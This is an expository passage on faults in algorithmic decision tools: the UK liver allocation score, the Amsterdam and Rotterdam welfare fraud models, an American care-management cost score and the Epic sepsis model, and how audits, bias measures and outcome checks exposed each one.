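Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, exposed the fault using simulated patients with chronic liver disease. They added a cancer to each patient, left everything else unchanged and ran the score again. A small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival without a transplant (a median ratio of 2.08), and a large one multiplied it by 1.49. Longer predicted survival on the waiting list lowers the score, so developing cancer made a patient less likely to get a liver.

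The methods paper shows that the cancer patients in the data were older than the others, with a median age of 58 against 53, but had livers in better condition. Their median bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21 against 57. Only 4 per cent were in hospital when they joined the list, compared with 17 per cent of the others. These figures partly support the suggestion by Narayanan and colleagues that the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Patients with both cancer and a badly failing liver were rare, so the cancer model was based on little data about them.

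The choice of reference year probably added to the problem. M1 had a hazard ratio for each year of registration, and the score treated all new patients as if they had registered in the first year of the data, which was 2006 for the non-cancer model and 2009 for the cancer model. In the non-cancer model, 2006 had the highest risk, and the hazard ratios for later years ranged from 0.21 to 0.80. In the cancer model, 2009 was one of the safer years, and the risk in 2011 was 2.6 times as high. New patients without cancer therefore started at the top of their range of risk, and those with cancer started near the bottom of theirs. Nobody could see this from the hazard ratios without knowing which year the computer assigned to new patients.

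The first warning was the small number of livers offered to cancer patients, which the scheme's monitoring committee noticed early on. Attia and colleagues report that these patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which sets allocation policy, agreed to set up a working unit to examine new estimates. The unit ran 14 simulations and compared them with what had happened to real patients in the scheme's first full financial year.

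The revised score came into use on 4 October 2022, five months before Attia and colleagues published their simulation. According to the methods paper, the working unit

- refitted the models to registrations from 2006 to 2016, where the original data had ended in 2012;
- put new patients in the most recent group of years;
- decided to keep only inputs that were statistically significant predictors;
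- replaced M1's baseline curves with estimates that drew on other registries, because few patients stay on the British list for more than two years.

The revision cut the number of inputs from 28 to 22 but kept age as an input and kept the five-year limit. In a joint response in April 2025, seven patient charities were still asking NHS Blood and Transplant whether the change had worked for people with cancer (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025).

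### Reading the printed weights

Cox regression counts as an interpretable method, but these tables are hard to read even for a specialist. The methods paper gives two hazard ratios for age in the original model for patients without cancer, 0.85 for each year of age and 1.00 for the square of age. A ratio of 1.00 means no effect, so risk appears to fall with age. But the squares are large numbers, so the decimals lost in rounding can reverse this result. If the model takes age in plain years, a 60-year-old has 0.29 times the risk of a 40-year-old when the second ratio is 1.001, and 2.1 times the risk when it is 1.002. Both values round to 1.00, so a reader of the table cannot tell which age group the model favours, although age was at the centre of the dispute.

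Bilirubin in the original cancer model is even harder to interpret. Its hazard ratio is 32,639.6, but another term multiplies the risk by 0.93 for each unit of sodium in the blood. At a typical sodium level of 138, the two nearly cancel and leave a ratio of about 1.5. Because 0.93 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.1, so the table does not show whether high bilirubin is dangerous. The statisticians warn against interpreting such terms separately.

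In the revised model for patients without cancer, being in hospital had a hazard ratio of 0.55, as if it nearly halved the risk of death. This suspicious number was easy to read, and it would lengthen an inpatient's predicted survival on the list and lower their score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, records that the organisation set this factor to zero on 23 May 2023 after committee discussions, but does not give the reason. If the reason was the odd direction, someone caught this fault by reading a weight, but only 18 months after the number appeared in the methods paper and seven months after the revised score came into use.

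### Who could see the faults

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected to the five-year limit. The group knew how the score would count survival, and it wrote through official channels that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the letter, could not establish why nothing came of it. They observe that public communications about the score focused on its inputs, when the problem was what it predicted. Even in a 2024 paper, the score's developers list the five-year limit as a drawback without mentioning that it lowers younger patients' priority.

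Many of the people who depended on the score knew little about it. Narayanan and colleagues retell a November 2023 Financial Times investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. She found out about the score by accident, and her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it. When she asked the National Health Service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

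Meredith learned how the score behaved from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who was one of Attia's co-authors. Anyone can use such a calculator, without knowing Cox regression, to change a patient's age while keeping the blood results the same and see how the score changes. The printed table leaves this effect unclear. But Meredith could do little with what she learned, because doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal against it.

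Her doctors might have been able to do more if they had understood the score. It covers only livers from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria. When a donor is declared dead after the heart stops, the liver goes to a transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. A doctor who knew that a young patient ranked low nationally could take that into account, although these livers carry about twice the risk of graft failure.

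Patient charities also had trouble finding out whether the score disadvantaged their members. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease whose patients are often younger. After speaking to Douglas Thorburn, who chaired the Liver Advisory Group, the charity told its members it had no reason to believe the score disadvantaged them in the way reported. The monitoring committee had raised no concern about PSC patients either, according to PSC Support's *Share your view on how livers are offered*. The charity changed its position after the 2024 modelling study. The committee had found the cancer fault fairly quickly from its counts, but such counts reveal a problem only if someone compares the right groups.

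### The case for the score

Allen, Taylor and colleagues give the developers' defence in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Before the launch, they simulated allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between them, using patients whose data had not been used to build the models, and selected the difference as the best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients lived longer after joining the list than they had before the scheme. Survival after transplantation did not get worse. According to the 2024 modelling study, death rates also became equal across the age range as livers moved from younger to older patients, so returning to the old pattern might lead to more deaths among older patients.

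Later monitoring is less clearly favourable. Of the patients who joined the list between March 2014 and March 2017, before the scheme began, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of registration. The ninety-month review reports 6 to 12 per cent for patients who joined after the scheme began, a period that includes the disruption of COVID-19. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

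Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved lives but doubt that predicting benefit is the reason. The UK introduced the score together with a national list, which let livers reach very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. The score may also measure urgency better than UKELD did. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes or show whether a score with a longer time horizon would have saved as many people.

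Some doctors also defend the cancer result on clinical grounds. A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify giving cancer patients fewer livers than their numbers suggest, but it does not justify the simulation result, in which the patient's liver stayed the same and only the cancer was new. Recurrence after surgery is also a reason for M2 to predict shorter survival with a transplant, whereas the fault was in M1. The same reader notes that MELD, a severity score that critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients.

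Deaths are an incomplete measure of harm. The charities' joint response includes accounts by a patient who waited more than three years and became too ill to work, and by another who had planned suicide while on the list. Both survived to receive a liver, so a count of waiting-list deaths would miss the harm to both. The charities asked NHS Blood and Transplant to include quality of life in the scheme, reconsider how much weight it gave to age, and have the calculation peer reviewed.

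### The 2025 review and the current policy

The latest policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), took effect on 3 October 2025 and kept the score. The score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, and 6 about the donor. A random draw sends offers of about one liver in ten to a separate list of patients with unusual complications, who are ranked by waiting time.

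By then a formal review was nearly over. Patients had been asked for their views in the spring, and PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) advertised webinars on 23 September where patients and charities could hear the draft recommendations. According to the charity's response, PSC Support's *NLOS*, one of the final recommendations is that the revised scheme should not use age. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe and the statistician Lisa Mumford as leaders of the work to implement the review. Rowe had served on the working unit that revised the score and co-wrote the paper that exposed the cancer fault. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reports that the organisation's statisticians were still studying the effects of the recommendations in November 2025. These documents give no date for a new score, and the October 2025 policy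 is the latest one confirmed to be in force.

Removing age from the score would probably raise the rank of many young patients. Some of the effect of age could return through other inputs, such as the type of liver disease, since some diseases mostly affect the young. The score would also still not count years of life gained beyond the five-year limit. If the invented 30-year-old and 65-year-old had the same disease and blood results, they would get the same score for the same liver, even though she would gain 32.5 years of life and he would gain 14.

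## Welfare fraud models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department chose a model that is much easier to read than the regressions behind Britain's liver score. In 2023 the department tested the model on live applications, found that it was biased and no better than caseworkers at picking the right cases, and abandoned it. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam had used a far less readable model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate.

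Amsterdam had reason to be careful because of an earlier scandal in the national government. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### Smart Check

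When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the first check. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find a real problem in a higher share of them, and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

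Lighthouse Reports' journalistic investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, an EBM that adds up a curve for each of 15 features. These include the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. The model flags every application that scores above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, one employee then checks whether the application needs investigating, another investigates it and a third makes the decision.

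The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Its staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", a judgement that the city admits is open to interpretation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

This difference affects what a score means. Suppose that half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, that 7 per cent of real applicants are, and that nothing else differs. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Real applicants include 7 investigation-worthy people for every 93 others, so the odds for them fall to 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096, a probability of about 9 per cent. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of being investigation-worthy.

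### Four ways to count errors by group

The city knew that the model's inputs could be correlated with nationality even though nationality was not one of them, so it compared the model's errors across groups. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first version of the model. The table shows the outcomes reconstructed from these measures for 10,000 applicants with Dutch nationality and 10,000 without.

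| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and investigation-worthy | 2,088 | 3,536 |
| Flagged, but not investigation-worthy | 1,370 | 1,768 |
| Not flagged, though investigation-worthy | 2,614 | 2,435 |
| Not flagged, and not investigation-worthy | 3,928 | 2,261 |

Each measure divides one of these counts, or the sum of two, by a different total. The published percentages, used here, match those calculated from the counts to within rounding.

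| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | All flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not investigation-worthy | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model's false positive rate is much higher for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it flags 44 per cent of those who are not Dutch, compared with 26 per cent of those who are. But its false discovery rate is higher for Dutch applicants, which means that a flag on a Dutch applicant is more often a mistake.

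The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that wrongful investigations harm people, so each group should bear an equal share of that harm. They thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency.

No choice of threshold could have equalised all four, because the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that is investigation-worthy, which here is 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. Two identities connect the measures:

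false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

flagged share = false positive share ÷ false discovery rate

If the city lowered the non-Dutch false positive rate to the Dutch level of 25.86 per cent, it would wrongly flag 10.4 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants, because only 40.3 per cent of non-Dutch applicants are not investigation-worthy. To equalise the false discovery rates as well, it would have to flag 26 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch ones. If it instead flagged an equal share of each group, the false discovery rates would be 30 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for Dutch ones.

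The city's own choice has a similar drawback. If the false positive share were 13.7 per cent in both groups, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports goes further and claims that reducing one kind of bias always increases another, but this does not follow from the identities. A perfect model would make no false positives, which would close three of the gaps. The fourth would shrink from 18 percentage points to 13, because the model would flag 47 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other. The trade-off is unavoidable only for models that make mistakes, which all real models do.

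The base rates also depend on the judgement of city staff. Both rates are far above the 7 per cent that caseworkers flagged in ordinary practice, so they don't describe everyone who applies for welfare. If staff were quicker to call a non-Dutch applicant's file suspicious, the 60 per cent is too high, and some of the people the model appears to have flagged correctly had done nothing wrong.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

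Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

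To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the training data contain 1,000 Western applicants, of whom 400 are investigation-worthy, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, of whom 600 are. The city counts each investigation-worthy Western applicant as 1.25 people and each investigation-worthy non-Western applicant as 0.83. Among applicants who are not investigation-worthy, it counts each Western applicant as 0.83 and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. After this weighting, both groups are 50 per cent investigation-worthy, so a feature that is only a proxy for nationality no longer helps the model predict the label.

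On the old applications, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants nearly the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and after reweighting they did even worse relative to others. The city told the journalists that it had not examined whether applicants had children.

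Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He said such biases would be hard to detect.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' were.

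In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The team had wanted perhaps another twelve months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink later told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

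### How far the Amsterdam figures can be trusted

European data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records, so they wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as its journalists know. The journalists had to trust the totals, though they saw no sign of tampering. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding, although the overall picture was the same. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so they cannot settle de Zwart's question about migrant women.

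The comparison between Smart Check and caseworkers is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center writes that a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. The worse accuracy and the extra investigations are easier to explain, because a threshold that is too low produces both. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

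### What the curves could show

Smart Check's curves show how each feature changes the score. If the score rose steeply with the number of addresses, for example, a reader could ask why moving house should be suspicious and whether migrants move more often. The journalists also used the disclosed model to score an invented applicant, much as Sarah Meredith used the online calculator for the liver score.

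Even the list of features was useful, because it gave people outside the city government something specific to criticise. The city showed its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer features and to leave out age. The council still rejected the project in March 2022. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. Showing the model's curves could not have resolved that objection. The city went ahead with the project.

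The curves could not show how the model treated non-Dutch applicants, because nationality was not a feature. To find out, the city had to link the scores to applicants' nationality and to the results of investigations. The city tested the reweighted model on old applications before using it on new ones in the pilot. The model's mistakes fell about equally on Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the old data, but more heavily on Dutch applicants in the new data. The curves could not show this change, because they were the same both times.

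The city could have found the low threshold on paper by comparing the model's average score with the 7 per cent of people whom caseworkers flagged. But that comparison needs only the model's scores, so it would work equally well for a model that nobody can interpret. Although the journalists had several versions of the model, they found no clear explanation for the reversed bias.

### Rotterdam's 315 features

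In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues examined the model that the consulting firm Accenture helped Rotterdam build. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. It had 315 features and combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Although a person can follow a single tree, they can't follow how all 500 add up to a score.

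Some of the model's features were caseworkers' opinions. In a story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a caseworker noted that the clothing, makeup or hairstyle of a woman called Sara was unsuitable for a job application. The model used notes like this to calculate its score. It did not use race, ethnicity or place of birth, but it did use fluency in Dutch.

An investigation could involve a request for bank statements, or a home visit in which officials reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Small errors led the city to cut or end people's benefits, or to demand large repayments. The city did not tell people that a model had selected them.

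The journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, then disclosed it by accident in a file of charts. Once they had the code, model and data, Braun and colleagues could test the model themselves. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. They tested the other features the same way. Being a woman, a parent or young raised the score, as did poor Dutch and money problems. A young mother with money problems who spoke little Dutch was among the people the model ranked as the highest risk.

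These tests are seriously limited because Braun and colleagues did not know which people in each group had committed fraud. They could therefore calculate only one of the four measures used in Amsterdam, the share of each group that was flagged. They also had only the training data, which do not represent all recipients.

According to Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than picking people at random. The city also had a script to check whether the highest-risk group contained too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status, but it confirmed that nobody had used the script.

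van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the bias before launch by looking critically at the list of features. They reproduce part of the city's ranking of features by importance, where age scores 100, a mother's age at the birth of her first child 11.2, the number of children 10.9 and being a woman 9.9. Few of the features describe anything people have done. The list also omits facts that bear directly on fraud, such as whether a person meets the conditions for the benefit.

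That argument is a persuasive reason to ask questions early, and it requires no access to the model. But an importance score shows only how much the model relies on a feature, not whether the feature raises or lowers the risk score. Based on the ranking alone, being a mother might have lowered the score, so the test with altered copies was needed to establish the direction.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings. External auditors had reported that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city also told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove.

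### The Delft hazard analysis

Researchers at Delft University of Technology later asked how much explanations could have helped in Rotterdam. Their method comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in aviation and other fields where software controls dangerous processes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident when outside conditions are at their worst. The system includes the people and institutions around the model. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and a highly reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

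Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, mapped how caseworkers, investigators, data scientists and the model influenced one another. They looked for control actions that someone might omit, mistime or carry out unsafely. They found five types of hazard and considered how much a faithful and meaningful explanation could, at best, help with each.

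| Hazard | How it could arise in Rotterdam | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model uses subjective or discriminatory features | Prompt officials to reconsider them |
| Misread results | Staff cannot challenge a ranking they do not understand | Describe the model's logic |
| Weak transparency | Recipients do not know that a model selected them | Nothing, until the city tells them |
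| Unreliable complaints | People who depend on benefits hesitate to complain, and cannot argue with a score | Show them what would lower it |
| Poor feedback | The model selects someone again after an investigation has cleared her | Nothing; officials need a rule about repeats |

Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five problems, which their discussion suggests are misread results and unreliable complaints. Even there, the practical obstacles are large. The 315 features form 49,455 pairs, too many for anyone to check for interactions. Some of the counterfactual explanations the researchers generated for the model changed as many as 70 features, which makes them useless as advice to a benefit recipient.

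Buszydlik and colleagues add that an interpretable model would not have removed the hazards either, partly because nobody could make sense of 315 features, even in a logistic regression. This objection applies less to Amsterdam's Smart Check, whose 15 features form only 105 pairs, few enough for an official to review them all. Reading a short model should therefore help more with misread results than the Rotterdam case suggests. But Smart Check's known faults are subjective labels and unrepresentative training cases, and Buszydlik and colleagues expect explanations to do little about such data quality problems.

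The number of hazards doesn't measure harm, because the hazards are hypothetical and one of them may have hurt many more people than the others. Rotterdam declined an interview, so the researchers worked from public documents. They acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the system's boundaries differently.

### Whether explanation or testing stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam's decision to stop looks like a success for responsible design, and the readable model may deserve some of the credit. A city that can describe its model in 15 features may find it easier to publish the details and invite criticism. Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and documents at once, while Rotterdam took nearly two years to do so. The Participation Council could discuss the features without training in statistics. If the city had kept a model with hundreds of features, the council's members might not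 have noticed that age was one of them.

The evidence that testing mattered is more direct, because Groot Wassink stopped the pilot over what it showed about bias. Amsterdam needed the model's flags, the outcomes of the investigations and each applicant's group to test for bias, and Rotterdam could have collected the same data for its model of 500 trees. Rotterdam had written a test but had no rule requiring someone to run it and act on the result. Dobbe's conditions for safe control include a similar requirement, that whoever controls a process must be able to find out its state through feedback and measurement.

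Amsterdam's early openness may also have had little to do with the type of model. Lighthouse Reports attributes it to the city's confidence that it had built a fair system. Rotterdam eventually released a model that nobody could read, and the journalists learned a great deal by running it.

The project team saw the same test results as Groot Wassink and wanted to continue, so the results alone do not explain his decision to stop. He had the authority to stop the project, and after the childcare scandal he could expect criticism if he did not. With only two cities to compare, nobody can separate the effects of politics, testing and readability with much confidence. But no one involved has pointed to a curve that revealed the bias or led to the decision.

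It's also unclear how much harm the decision prevented. It ended a pilot that was sending more people to investigators than before. But the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own measurements wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a choice in favour of a biased process. No curves show how caseworkers decide, but the city can count their mistakes by group, as it has already done. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

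## Two hospital tools whose faults were found by checking outcomes

Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check by comparing its flags with the results of investigations. Researchers similarly found faults in two widely used American hospital tools by comparing the tools' scores with what later happened to patients. One tool chose patients for extra care, but it predicted their medical costs instead of how ill they were. The other warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from steps doctors took because they already suspected sepsis.

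### A score that predicted spending

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to decide which patients to enrol. According to industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used scores.

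The score uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, procedures and costs, but not race. It is trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital that supplied the data, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. Doctors considered patients above the 55th percentile case by case.

Obermeyer and colleagues had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, test results and costs. They could therefore compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score turned out to be, and how much their care cost.

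| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients had to be sicker to reach the threshold. At equal scores, they had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, on average $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, work and child care demands, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors.

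A developer who tested the score only against its target, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault when they used illness as the outcome instead and compared it by race.

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the effect on selection with a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the original score's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had that year, which a model can only estimate in advance.

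They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. The highest-risk patients picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for a larger share of all chronic conditions than those picked by the total-cost model, but a smaller share of all costs (12.1 per cent compared with 16.5 per cent).

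### Sensible weights for the wrong target

Reading the care-management score's weights would probably not have revealed this fault. Suppose a simple version of the score were

expected cost = $600 × chronic conditions + 0.7 × last year's spending

A patient with five conditions who spent $4,000 last year has an expected cost of $5,800. A patient with four conditions who spent $5,000 has an expected cost of $5,900 and ranks higher despite being less ill. Yet the weights on illness and past spending are both positive and may be exactly right for predicting cost. A feature attribution for the sicker patient would assign $3,000 of the expected cost to illness and $2,800 to past spending, which is faithful to the model and looks reasonable.

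A sceptical reader might ask why past spending should help decide who gets a nurse. The answer would be that the model predicts cost, which a description of the target shows without any weights. The fault was in what the designers chose to predict, as with the five-year limit in the liver score.

Specialists knew that the algorithm predicted cost, and they accepted that target. The Society of Actuaries measured how accurately ten widely used algorithms, including this one, predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of target reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. They also note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients with the same needs. Someone who knew that research could have predicted the direction of the bias, though not its size,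 from a one-line description of the target.

Doctors at the hospital did little to correct the score's bias against Black patients, even though they had extra information about the patients referred to them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked patients at random within the same score bands, and 26.9 per cent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

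When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a future version, so the 2019 figures show better scores on existing data but don't show whether care improved.

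### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic says it studied hundreds of possible variables and settled on 50 (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Healthcare IT News).

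Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the tool, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), when hundreds of hospitals already had it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. The tool's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance), well below the performance Epic had reported.

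At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. About one in eight of the flagged stays, 843, involved sepsis. In 660 of these, the patient got timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves 183 patients whom the alert might have helped, about one for every 38 flags.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he objected that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital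 factors* reports that the model was also less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that uses these orders relies on a suspicion the doctor already has, which is a form of target leakage.

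An invented example shows how this can inflate a model's accuracy. Of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 80 of them, and for 90 of the other 900 patients. A model that flags a patient whenever a doctor orders antibiotics gives doctors no new information, yet it has an AUC of 0.85. If a tester counts only the scores from before the order, every patient has the same score and the AUC falls to 0.5.

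Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this kind of test on the real model. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had recognised a case. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

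| Scores included in the test | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the sepsis tool's flags were right about as often as random picks from the ward. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the problem as a mismatch between when the model gets information and when that information matters to clinicians.

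Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data on each patient. The test also used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours, so they could have many more chances to record a high score by accident. This could push the AUC below the model's real ability.

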